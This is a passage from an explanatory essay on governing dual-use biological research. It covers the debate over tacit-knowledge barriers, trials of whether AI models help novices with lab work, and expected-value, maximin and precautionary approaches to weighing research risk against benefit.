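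Three scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and four colleagues answered this argument in October 2026 in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026). They object that people use “tacit knowledge” for everything from handling basic equipment to the intuition of a leading specialist, and they instead treat basic laboratory skill and expert judgment as separate barriers. By their estimate, a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to carry out a whole procedure in the right order, or to recognise a common failure, takes weeks to months. They estimate that learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions, or to work out why something has failed when nobody has documented the problem, can take years.

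They accept that novices' lack of expert judgment is a real obstacle, but they think critics have exaggerated how hard the basic skills are to learn. US universities and colleges awarded about 131,500 biological and biomedical degrees in 2022. About 7,500 students, including teenagers, enter an international competition in engineering biology each year, and amateurs work in community laboratories or at home. Training materials are easy to find, and many procedures tolerate some mistakes.

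These figures show that many people can learn laboratory work. However, most of them had teachers and working equipment, and anyone who finishes a biology degree is no longer a novice. The learning times were estimated by experienced scientists rather than measured in an experiment.

The main disagreement is about which skills a dangerous act would require. Jia and colleagues think that the simplest forms of misuse require only basic skills. Ouagrham-Gormley's cases suggest that producing a working weapon requires much more. Outsiders cannot easily settle this, since a detailed public answer would help an attacker. A research group knows its own technique, so it is better placed to tell whether the hard part takes practice that anyone could get or judgment that takes years to acquire. A project that turns expert judgment into a routine step removes the barrier that both sides agree is real.

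### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners do such work. Between June and August 2025, 153 volunteers each attended up to 39 four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the ordinary internet. The other 77 could also use the leading AI models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

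The volunteers attempted five tasks representing skills that scientists use to produce viruses. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and their only training was in safety and in how to use AI. They had to choose their supplies from a list that included items they did not need, and they could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

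The main measure was whether a volunteer completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 people without it (6.6%). A gap that small could easily be due to chance.

Other results were more favourable to AI. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant across all the volunteers. The clearest difference was in one of the more routine tasks, which 68.8% of the AI group completed, against 55.3% of the internet group. Among volunteers who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap in that task was statistically significant. The AI group also finished it about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate in 21 of them. After seeing the results, they pooled the data and estimated that AI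 made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

Both groups of volunteers rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over time, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Those who used AI most did no better in the routine task than those who used it least, so access to a good AI model seems to have been less useful to people who could not tell good advice from bad.

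The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people finished the core tasks, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and 73% for a tripling.

It is also hard to say whether a real attacker would do better or worse than the volunteers. The volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain anything secretly. They practised separate skills, some in simplified form, and never had to combine them into a complete project. But they had only eight weeks, and could not study the tasks at home or ask anyone for help. They were paid for their time, and probably few of them cared as much about the outcome as an attacker would.

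Both sides of the dispute over tacit knowledge can find support in these results. More than half of the volunteers who had only the internet completed the routine task, even though the researchers had expected it to be difficult because people usually learn such skills from a mentor. But about 94% of all the volunteers failed to complete the core tasks. Nine succeeded, five of them without AI, and in a population of millions even a small minority who can teach themselves is a great many people.

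### Bad advice or clumsy hands

Researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the volunteers' notebooks and AI conversations to find out why so many had failed (Rodriguez et al., 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). They looked closely at one core task that began with planning at a computer. The original analysis had recorded 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, but only 12 went on to complete the task, which made it look as though most had failed at the bench.

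However, many of the 56 had asked for several items, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people had a plan that could have worked. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the practical part was about 41%, roughly twice what it had seemed. Part of the failure therefore came from wrong advice, which better models can correct without making anyone more skilful. That figure may be slightly too high, because people who planned correctly may also have been more careful in the practical work.

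Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of these consequential mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They conclude that trials with newer models could find more uplift. In November 2026 they still described such trials as future work, so the best laboratory evidence concerned models already more than a year old.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has reported more worrying results. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI found that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult virology task as those using only the internet. Its internal studies also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with the help of AI. The first result is about plans, and the American volunteers show how much can go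 wrong between a plan and a finished task. The second doesn't show how much the AI helped, because some of those volunteers succeeded with only the internet.

*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports on an Institute for Security and Technology survey of over 100 national security specialists. Seventy per cent thought that AI already made the development of a biological weapon meaningfully more likely, or would within two or three years. They saw the lower barrier for less skilled people and states as the main threat.

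Experts have misjudged this before, however. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group in the American trial would complete the core tasks, far more than did. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Their estimate rose less than the uplift, presumably because novices with AI are only one possible cause of such an outbreak and would still face obstacles outside the laboratory.

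### What to assume about the next few years

A project that begins now may not publish its results for four or five years, and anyone will be able to use them for decades after that. Evidence about what novices can do goes out of date much sooner. A co-author of the American trial, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, noted that companies released four new leading models while the trial was running. Evidence dates quickly in medical research, too. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier. If a committee relied on such a trial to approve a four-year project, the model tested would be nearly six years old by the time the project's results appeared.

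A research group can reasonably assume that a lack of basic laboratory skill will not stop a determined beginner by the time its project ends. Many of the volunteers learned a supposedly difficult skill in eight weeks without a teacher. The need for expert judgment is a stronger barrier at present, and the group may count it when describing today's danger. But it should not approve a project that would be safe only if this barrier lasted, because AI now gets right some of the advice it got wrong in 2025. No official body measures how difficult a technique is for beginners, so the group cannot expect a warning when the difficulty disappears.

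The evidence does not support assuming that a novice will soon be able to do anything a specialist can, and that assumption would make nearly every advance in microbiology look like a weapon. The group can instead ask what would still prevent readers from doing serious damage if they all had a patient and competent adviser. If they would still need a large facility, a rare material or years of work by a team, the result may remain out of reach for most people. If the only remaining obstacle is the one the project intends to remove, the group should treat the result as something it is giving to everyone.

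Changes elsewhere can also make the project more dangerous after the committee has approved it. In the invented example, suppose better advice raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 1% while the research is under way. The expected number of attacks rises from 0.01 to 0.1, although the group has done nothing differently. If the project also makes ten times as many people able to try, the number rises to 1, because the two effects multiply. The project then adds 0.9 expected attacks, compared with 0.09 if the advice had not improved.

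The imaginary committee could therefore ask the applicants to list the difficulties they expect to prevent misuse of the simpler technique. The team could review the list every year and before publishing or sharing anything, with help from someone who follows what novices and AI models can do. It would need to agree in advance which changes would make it stop or redesign the work.

A research group also needs a wider margin of safety than a company that can change its product after release. The METR article suggests running large trials about twice a year and accepts that a company might operate at a somewhat higher risk for a few months between them, but only if it could still tighten its safeguards should a trial go badly. A group that has published a method cannot do that, so it has to allow for what novices may be able to do several years later.

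## How can possible harm be weighed against scientific benefit?

Even a committee that knew exactly what novices could do with a new technique would have to decide how much danger to accept for the sake of a treatment. One way to compare uncertain harms with uncertain benefits is to calculate the expected value of each option, by multiplying the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Governments and companies have long done this for power stations and mines. In *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem*, Thomas Douglas (2013) asks how well this method would work for dual-use research and how much of it could be defended against objections.

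### Douglas's procedure

A group following the procedure lists the possible outcomes of each option, combines them into possible futures, and gives each future a value and a probability. It then calculates the expected value of each option and chooses the option with the highest.

Douglas gives the example of a scientist thinking of studying how a flu virus might become able to spread between people through the air. The results have a 50% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives, and a 5% chance of helping someone carry out an attack that kills 100,000.

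| What happens | Probability | Lives saved minus lives lost | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, no attack | 47.5% | 5,000 | 2,375 |
| Attack, no vaccine | 2.5% | −100,000 | −2,500 |
| Both | 2.5% | −95,000 | −2,375 |
| Neither | 47.5% | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to −2,500, while leaving the project alone has a value of zero, so the scientist should leave it alone. The vaccine is ten times as likely as the attack, but the attack would kill twenty times as many people as the vaccine would save.

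A real calculation would need far more rows. An attack could be large or small and could happen more than once. The finding might help against existing diseases, or alarm politicians into preparing better for an epidemic. Douglas would also let the group count the value of knowledge for its own sake, if it has any, and the money the project uses. There are usually more than two options, and declining the project rarely guarantees an outcome of zero, because someone else may make the same discovery.

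He sees three attractions in the procedure. It matches the common-sense idea that benefits and harms count for more when they are larger or more likely. It fits consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge actions by their results. It also has a track record outside science.

### A worked example

Suppose the imaginary committee's applicants expect their treatment to save 100 lives a year for 20 years, or 2,000 in all. Their simpler technique would also add a 1 in 100,000 chance each year, over the same 20 years, of an attack that kills 10 million people. The expected number of deaths is

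20 × 1/100,000 × 10,000,000 = 2,000.

The project exactly breaks even, but the committee's estimate of the probability could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Expected deaths would fall to 200 if the true probability is one in a million, which would make the project look excellent, but would rise to 20,000 if it is one in 10,000.

If the committee thinks the three probabilities are equally plausible, it should expect 7,400 deaths, the average of 200, 2,000 and 20,000. It therefore has more reason to refuse than if it were certain of the middle probability, which would give an expected 2,000 deaths.

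Now suppose a safer method would lead to the same treatment two years later without making the dangerous technique any easier. It would save 1,800 of the 2,000 people over the 20 years, so the committee can credit the original project with saving only the other 200.

| Added yearly chance of an attack | Expected deaths | Balance with no safer route | Balance with a safer route |
|---|---|---|---|
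| 1 in 1,000,000 | 200 | +1,800 | 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2,000 | 0 | −1,800 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 | −18,000 | −19,800 |

Once there is an alternative, the project's benefit matches its expected harm only on the most favourable estimate. The committee can then turn it down without settling the probability of an attack, which depends on what an unknown person will want to do in fifteen years. Nobody can find that out, but scientists can usually establish whether another method would work.

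### Objections to the procedure

Douglas does not say whether the objections to his procedure are right. He asks what would be left of it if they were.

Some critics say that no single scale measures everything that matters. A count of lives leaves out illness. Health economists use years of life adjusted for health, which capture illness but not, for example, the privacy people would lose to new security measures after a major attack. Others object that a group often has to guess the probabilities and values. Douglas replies that the group can still make the best calculation available and treat the answer as an imperfect guide. The group might choose an option with a lower expected value because the scale missed one of that option's advantages, or because the option's outcomes were more certain.

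Doing the calculation properly also takes time and money, and the people doing it may be biased. They may exaggerate the probability of events they remember vividly, or fail to grasp how much worse a million deaths are than a thousand. But experts who rely on intuition have biases too, and writing down the numbers may make those biases easier to spot. To save time, a committee could do the full calculation only for the hard cases. Douglas points out that someone can believe the right choice is the one with the highest expected value without believing that anyone should calculate it every time.

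Two of the objections would apply even if the calculation were perfect. First, a cautious person may reasonably turn down a gamble that is favourable on average. Second, the calculation ignores who causes the harm, although many philosophers would give less weight to deaths that a researcher neither intended nor directly caused. Douglas suggests keeping expected value as the default, so that anyone who wants to give an outcome more or less weight must argue for it and state how much.

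Stating the weight is useful because it shows how much the result depends on it. Even a generous discount for the stranger's guilt matters less than an ordinary error in the probability. If the committee counted deaths at a stranger's hands as half as important as other deaths, the worked example would come out 1,000 lives ahead instead of level. But if the attack were also ten times as likely as the applicants thought, the project would be 8,000 lives behind, even with that discount.

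### Why the figures are hard to get

The probability of misuse depends on what people decide to do, and there have been too few biological attacks to calculate a reliable rate, so forecasts are the main substitute. In the survey that accompanied the American trial of novices, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely people were to cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median answer was 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. The range narrowed considerably after respondents saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* also found a median of 0.3% a year when 46 specialists forecast the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people.

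A committee needs to know how much one project adds to the risk of catastrophe. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* makes this kind of estimate for AI by combining historical cases with expert opinion. It estimates that if AI enabled many more science graduates to make a dangerous pathogen and plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Each step of the estimate requires judgment, and there would be even less evidence for a single laboratory technique.

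The risk of a laboratory accident is hard to estimate, even though there have been many accidents to learn from. Resnik (2024), in *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, observes that experts' estimates of the accident risk of the 2011 bird flu experiments differed "by several orders of magnitude". Laboratories report accidents in different ways, and he suspects that people's views on whether the research is justified affect their estimates of how dangerous it is.

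Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, reports two of the competing estimates. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby put the chance of causing a pandemic at between 0.01% and 0.1% for each year that a high-containment laboratory did such work. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the experiments, started from the same data but allowed for his laboratory's special precautions, and estimated one pandemic every 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby, whose lower figure is still more than three million times higher than his, disputed his estimate. According to Undark, a science magazine, some experts think nobody can produce reliable figures from the existing data and that trying to might even do harm.

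The benefits may be even harder to estimate than the risks. Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, point out that analysts can at least list the steps by which an accident would become a pandemic. With basic research, they often cannot even list the possible benefits, because its purpose is to discover what nobody yet knows. Critics accused the scientists who reconstructed the 1918 flu virus of promising vague future benefits, but those scientists later argued that the work had helped in managing the 2009 flu pandemic. When the American government commissioned a review of gain-of-function research, the reviewers quantified the risk of accidents and some security risks, but described the benefits only in words. They did not quantify the risk that someone would misuse the published information, the risk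 that matters most for a technique that novices could learn.

Farquhar and colleagues propose that independent experts estimate a project's risk and turn it into a price, which funders would include in the cost of the grant. Reviewers would judge the scientific merits as they do now, but weigh them against the project's full cost to society. Laboratories could instead buy insurance against accidents, but insurance would work poorly for misuse because a court might never establish which paper a terrorist had relied on.

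Putting a price on a project's risk would help a funder choose between two projects of similar promise. It could also mislead, because it prices the lives at risk but not those the research might save. At roughly $8 million a life, the 2,000 expected deaths in the worked example would add about $16 billion to the cost of the grant. No reviewer would approve the grant at that cost, even though the treatment would save as many people.

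Inaccurate estimates do not always change the decision. Resnik's slides for *The Ethics of Gain-of-Function Studies* include an invented study with a one in four chance of saving 4,000 lives, the same chance of an accident that kills eight, and a tiny chance of misuse that kills 10,000. If the probability of misuse is 1 in 10,000, publishing saves an expected 997 lives on balance. If misuse is a hundred times more likely, the figure is still 898, and the answer changes only when the probability reaches about one in ten. In the worked example, the possible attack is a thousand times as deadly as the one in the slides, and a tenfold error is enough to make a project whose risks and benefits are balanced look indefensible. A committee should therefore test how wrong its estimates would have to be to change its decision.

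### Choosing a rule for gambles

The US National Institutes of Health commissioned Selgelid's analysis after the government paused funding for some gain-of-function research in 2014. He doubted that better estimates would resolve the disagreement, because people can agree on every probability and still disagree about which risks to take.

In Selgelid's main example, doing no research leaves a 10% chance that bird flu will naturally develop into a pandemic that kills 100 million people, which amounts to 10 million expected deaths. Research might lead to better control measures, but an accident or attack might also start a pandemic. Selgelid calculates that, overall, research reduces the expected deaths to 9.66 million, so the rule of maximising expected value favours it. But research also brings a one in a thousand chance of a pandemic worse than any that would have arisen naturally, killing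 at least a billion people. If that chance were 1.2 in a thousand, the same rule would favour doing no research.

Selgelid compares weighing harm against scientific benefit to a bet on one roll of a die. The player loses $100,000 on a six and wins $20,001 on any other number. On average the player gains 83 cents, but almost anyone who would have to sell their house to pay the debt would refuse. He suggests that it may likewise be reasonable to give up some expected benefit to avoid a small chance of a billion deaths.

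The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It would rule out both the bet and the research. Selgelid thinks it can go too far, because it would also forbid a project with enormous and very likely benefits if the project's worst outcome were even slightly worse than that of doing nothing. Resnik points out in his slides that, under maximin, he shouldn't fly to Washington to give a talk, because the plane might crash.

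The opposite rule, maximax, is to choose the option with the best possible outcome, however unlikely. People who buy lottery tickets follow it, and Selgelid suspects that people also follow it in some speculative research. Maximax would favor going ahead in the worked example, while maximin would rule it out and expected value would not settle the question.

Selgelid considers all three legitimate aims whose importance depends on the situation. Maximin deserves more weight when the stakes are high and maximax when they are low. Expected value is most convincing when the stakes are low or people can take the same gamble many times, since gains and losses then tend to average out. But this averaging helps little when a single loss would be a catastrophe. A funder that approved 1,000 projects like the worked example could expect to save two million lives but would also have about an 18% chance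 of contributing to at least one attack that killed 10 million people.

### Who takes the risk

In this calculation, a life saved in one place cancels a death in another. In the worked example, the research benefits patients who have a particular infection and can get the treatment. The attack could kill people who don't have the infection, live in countries that can't afford the treatment, and have never heard of the research. Resnik notes that laboratory workers can consent to the dangers of their jobs, but their neighbours and the wider public usually can't.

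Institutions can also leave others to pay for their mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues describe how poorly maintained drains at Pirbright, a British research site, caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in 2007. Nobody could show that a specific party had been negligent, so the government paid for the slaughter of animals, farmers lost business, and shoppers paid more for food.

Imposing a risk on people without their consent must sometimes be acceptable, because otherwise nobody could drive. Selgelid discusses a test from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who holds that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk. Others may override this right only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits each person exposed. Drivers endanger one another, but nearly everyone benefits from the roads. Dangerous research is harder to justify under this test, because poor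 countries with weak health systems would suffer most in a pandemic and often wait longest for new medicines.

Selgelid thinks the test is too strict because some unfairness is unavoidable and a very large benefit might outweigh a small amount of it. He would treat a risk as more acceptable the more fairly people share its benefits and burdens. A country that pays for dangerous research could make this distribution fairer by making the results widely available, protecting the people most vulnerable to an accident or attack, and compensating anyone the research harms. The imaginary committee could require the applicants to license their treatment cheaply in poor countries, although no licence would compensate for 10 million deaths.

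Selgelid's final framework covers how important the research question is, whether the benefits are likely to exceed the risks, whether a less dangerous study would do as well, and how manageable the remaining danger would be. It also includes fairness, the quality of the evidence, the public's attitude to risk, and acceptance in other countries. There is no formula or pass mark, and a project can make up for a weakness in one respect with a strength in another. The framework gives clear advice about projects that do well or badly on everything, but Selgelid accepts that there may be no clear right answer for those in between.

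### When one outcome decides everything

In the worked example, the project has a 99.98% chance of doing only good, and all the expected deaths come from the 0.02% chance that the attack happens.

More extreme outcomes can dominate the calculation. Suppose a committee member adds a one in a billion chance each year that the technique will lead to human extinction. If the committee counts only the eight billion people alive today, this adds 160 expected deaths. If it also counts a trillion future people who would never be born, this adds about 20,000, ten times all the other harm. If it still counts those future people but lowers the probability to one in a trillion, this adds only about 20. The committee could not establish from any evidence which probability is correct, yet its choice between them would determine the result.

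The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *The Ethics of Global Catastrophic Risk from Dual-Use Bioengineering* notes that ethical views that value everyone equally often make preventing global catastrophe a top priority, because so many people would suffer.

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy examined whether speeding up science would do more good than harm. He compared the historical benefits of science with forecasts of biological catastrophe from specialists and from generalists with good forecasting records. When he left out the possible end of civilisation, the benefits outweighed the harm on both groups' forecasts. The benefits would remain larger unless new dangers killed more than about 0.15% of the population each year.

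Once he included extinction, the answer depended on whether he believed the specialists or the generalists, because the specialists' forecasts implied a yearly risk about 140 times higher. Under one version of his model, the specialists' figures meant that anyone who thought the future was worth more than 100 years of humanity's present welfare should oppose speeding up science. Only someone who put an extremely high value on the distant future would oppose it on the generalists' figures.

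Clancy thinks the generalists are more likely to be right, partly because specialists' earlier predictions of biological attacks appear to have been too high. The specialists had estimated the chances that various groups would carry out such attacks between 2013 and 2022. Their middle estimates added up to 2.75 attacks and their lowest to 1.23, but there was apparently only one. A single attack is very weak evidence about extinction, as Clancy more or less concedes. He puts the chance that faster science is not worth the risk of extinction at about 6%.

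Clancy also admits that a large enough loss in that 6% could outweigh the gains in the other 94%. He chooses not to finish the calculation because he distrusts models that go so far beyond historical experience, which he regards as closer to thought experiments. He would rather pursue faster science and lower risk as separate aims. He worries that expected value may let a barely imaginable disaster outweigh every other consideration, whereas the worry in Selgelid's gambler example is that it is not cautious enough about disasters.

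Clancy's solution suits science as a whole better than it suits a single dangerous project, and he makes an exception for fields such as gain-of-function research, where the risks are unusually prominent. A committee can't leave a danger to a separate programme when the proposal it is reviewing would create that danger. It can, however, do the calculation with and without the most extreme outcome, extinction. If the answer is the same, the committee doesn't have to settle the argument about extinction. If the answer changes, the decision depends on that outcome, and the committee can ask the applicants and their critics for evidence that the project could really cause it.

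### The cost of saying no

A committee that turns down a project can easily overlook any harm this causes, because it will never meet the people the project might have saved. Jacobsen, Mattison and colleagues (2014), in *Biosecurity in Emerging Life Sciences Technologies, a Canadian Public Health Perspective*, therefore insist on asking "what happens if we do not do this research" as well as what happens if we do.

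Science as a whole has very large benefits. Clancy estimates that an average dollar spent on it does 60 to 70 times as much good as giving the dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year, because small improvements in health and income reach billions of people for decades. Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* (2024) reports that scientists routinely use gain-of-function methods to develop vaccines, viruses that attack cancer cells, and treatments for infections, although some experts doubt that the most dangerous experiments have much to offer. A ban on all these methods would prevent far more good than a ban on only the disputed experiments.

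Turning down research can also leave people without a defence. In Selgelid's example, doing so results in 340,000 expected deaths, because bird flu may start a pandemic whether or not anyone studies it. Clancy adds that if biological dangers grow, scientists will probably work on solutions, and faster progress would then shorten the dangerous period.

Strict rules may also drive away talent. Selgelid reports warnings that heavier regulation could discourage scientists from entering some fields. Refusing a project does not prevent harm if the same work moves to a less careful laboratory. Farquhar and colleagues note that if only some countries charged for risk, research might move to places that manage it less well, though they expect many scientists to stay because they want to work at leading laboratories.

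But refusing one project usually loses less than the project's whole value, because the money goes to another proposal and most of the staff can do other useful work. If the next proposal on the list would save 1,500 lives with no special danger, refusing the project in the worked example would lose 500 lives rather than 2,000. Redirecting the money and staff may not make up for all of the loss, because a specialist team can't change fields overnight and its patients may have no prospect of another treatment.

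Waiting for better evidence also does harm. In the worked example, each year of delay leads to 100 deaths, so a three-year study of the risk would lead to 300. The study may well be justified if it could show that the expected deaths from the project are 20,000 rather than 200. It would be a poor use of three years if the committee already knew that a safer method would bring nearly all of the benefit.

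## Should some projects be ruled out without weighing?

The imaginary committee calculated carefully, but the project's benefits only equalled its harms on one estimate, and it looked indefensible on another. For some kinds of work, a group might do better to decide in advance. A red line is a kind of project that a group or field agrees not to do, whatever the balance of benefit and harm in a particular case. The most ambitious recent attempt to draw one concerns mirror life, which nobody can yet make.

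### Why a rule might do better than a sum

Reviewers need probabilities to calculate expected harm, but they may have nothing to base them on. *The Precautionary Principle and the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Clarke, 2013) uses the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where reliable evidence supports a probability, and uncertainty, where it does not. Most real decisions involve both, but deliberate misuse is much closer to uncertainty than to risk. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) describes reviewers as having to judge whether unspecified people will use a finding to develop an unspecified capability at an unspecified time.

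Some harm also cannot be undone. A committee that funds a disappointing project can choose better next year, but it cannot correct a permanent catastrophe. The German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat), which studied dual-use research at its government's request, recommends that people choosing between options with predictable and controllable consequences pick the one whose consequences they can best reverse. An expected-value calculation can account for reversibility only if someone assigns a numerical value to being able to change course.

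Weighing projects case by case is also open to bias, because researchers who assess their own projects have a conflict of interest and committees come under pressure. In 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, recommended withholding details of the two bird flu papers. In March 2012 it reversed itself, by twelve votes to six on one of the papers, citing new information about the risks and benefits. But one member complained in a leaked letter, which Rappert quotes, of a bias toward finding a way "to get us out of this difficult situation". A rule adopted before anyone has done the work is less exposed to such pressure.

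Even an unbiased committee can do worse than a rule that refuses every project of a certain kind. Suppose, with invented figures, that the committee receives 50 such proposals, only one of which is worth its danger, and judges nine in ten correctly. It will probably approve the good one, but it will also approve about five of the 49 bad ones, so roughly 85% of its approvals will be mistakes. Refusing all 50 would lose one good project and avoid about five bad ones. If half the proposals were worth doing, the same committee would approve 22 or 23 good projects and two or three bad ones, and refusing them all would be much harder to defend. A rule therefore suits a kind of project that is almost never worth its danger, especially when a single wrong approval could be disastrous.

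### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known rule for such cases is the precautionary principle, which allows restraint before anyone has established the harm. Clarke traces it to Sweden and West Germany in the late 1960s. Its supporters disliked many government decisions based on cost-benefit analysis, which often left out harms that scientists had not fully proved. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. By the time scientists had established that asbestos caused lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

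The precautionary principle has at least 20 versions. Under the weak version in the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. People can still weigh harms against benefits, but they may not ignore a harm just because nobody has proved it. Clarke (2009), in *New technologies, common sense and the paradoxical precautionary principle*, finds that weak versions do not differ importantly from cost-benefit analysis. The imaginary committee already follows the weak version, since it counted an attack that might never happen.

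A strong precautionary rule replaces the weighing, so an activity's benefits do not matter, however large they are. Clarke's example comes from a 1994 European conference on the protection of the seas, which declared that if the worst case is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about an activity's safety is enough to stop it.

The usual objection to a strong version of the principle is that it forbids everything. Clarke imagines a country running short of energy. The principle rules out nuclear power because it could cause a disaster, burning more fossil fuel because it would worsen climate change, and asking people to use less energy because that might cause unrest. Medical research has the same difficulty. A vaccine is a precaution, but studying it might help an attacker, and without it a natural epidemic might kill just as many people. A committee that applied the strong version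 consistently would have to forbid both doing the study and leaving it undone.

Caution can also do harm. Americans who avoided flying after the 11 September attacks caused an estimated 350 extra road deaths in the last three months of 2001, more than the 266 passengers and crew who died on the four planes. In 2013, scientists reported a new botulinum toxin that existing antidotes seemed unable to neutralise, and a journal published the paper without the toxin's genetic sequence. Imperiale and Casadevall (2018), in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, call leaving it out responsible given the apparent threat, but note that this kept other laboratories from checking the finding or working on a remedy. Later research showed that existing antidotes worked against the toxin.

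Defenders of the strong version of the principle can restrict it to dangers above some threshold. Clarke calls this a "Goldilocks strategy", because a high threshold exempts many of the dangers people were worried about and a low one brings back the contradiction. He thinks people rarely notice the contradiction because they apply the principle to one option at a time, usually the one with the most vivid danger. Talk of a "dual-use dilemma" makes this worse by suggesting there are only two options. A company that could develop several drugs with overlapping benefits and dangers should compare all of them instead of approving or refusing each in isolation.

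Clarke also criticizes the precautionary principle that Kuhlau and colleagues wrote for the life sciences, which obliges scientists to take precautionary measures whenever there is "serious and credible concern" that legitimate work threatens health or security. He argues that if this means only that serious dangers call for serious remedies, ordinary cost-benefit analysis already requires that. If it means that no project may proceed until researchers have addressed every concern, it runs into the contradiction. It might instead be a reminder to consider misuse, which would be useful only if scientists tend to forget. In a footnote, Clarke credits Thomas Douglas with a reason to think they do, which is the tradition of denying that scientists are responsible for how others use their results.

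The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the philosopher Stephen Gardiner would reserve the maximin rule, which judges each option by its worst outcome, for cases that meet four conditions. First, nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence. Second, the people deciding care little about what they could gain beyond the safe option. Third, the other options could end in something unacceptable. Fourth, that outcome is realistic. The treatment before the imaginary committee fails the second condition, because patients care a great deal about 2,000 lives.

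### Who has to prove what

When nobody knows whether a project is dangerous, it goes ahead if critics must show that it is dangerous and stops if the researchers must show that it is safe enough. This burden of proof makes little difference where evidence is plentiful, but evidence about catastrophic misuse is nearly always scarce, so the choice of who carries the burden may decide whether a project goes ahead. A 1998 meeting at Wingspread, in the United States, produced a well-known version of the precautionary principle that places the burden on those who propose an activity.

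Reviewers of research have usually placed the burden of proof on critics. Rappert found that they typically assumed a study's benefits but expected someone to substantiate its risks. He could find no formal civilian review since 2003 that had judged the risks greater than the benefits. Of 16,000 manuscripts submitted to the American Society for Microbiology's journals, three received an extra security review. The Wellcome Trust, a large British funder, flagged two applications between 2009 and early 2014 and rejected both for their scientific quality. Finding a danger could even help a project, because it suggested that more work on countermeasures was needed.

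These counts, like the figures from *Nature*, cannot show that the reviewers were lenient. Rappert also cites a 2007 survey in which nearly one in six American scientists said they had changed their work because of worries about bioterrorism. Only 16% of those approached completed the survey, so the true share is unknown, but some scientists probably hold back before any committee sees a proposal. Still, reviewers who demand evidence of harm but assume benefit will approve almost every project, dangerous or not.

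The German Ethics Council (2014) took a contrary position after the dispute over bird flu research. It recommended that researchers be required by law to consult a new national commission before starting dual-use research of concern, and that funders pay for such work only with the commission's approval. The commission would ask whether the expected benefits justified the risks, so it could not assume the benefits.

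The council's full opinion is milder than Edwards (2014) suggests in *Taking Stock of Security Concerns Related to Synthetic Biology*, which reads the council as placing the burden of proof on scientists. The council worries that completely reversing the burden could restrict a great deal of research that nobody has shown to be harmful, and it presumes that freedom is better than restriction in case of doubt. The state needs plausible grounds for expecting severe damage before it restricts research, but not proof. On this view, critics have to make a credible case first, and the researchers then have to explain why the work is worth doing anyway.

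Nobody can prove that a result will never help a murderer, so requiring such proof would in effect ban the research. A funder that wants researchers to carry the burden of proof should therefore tell them what evidence would be enough.

### Three questions instead of a list

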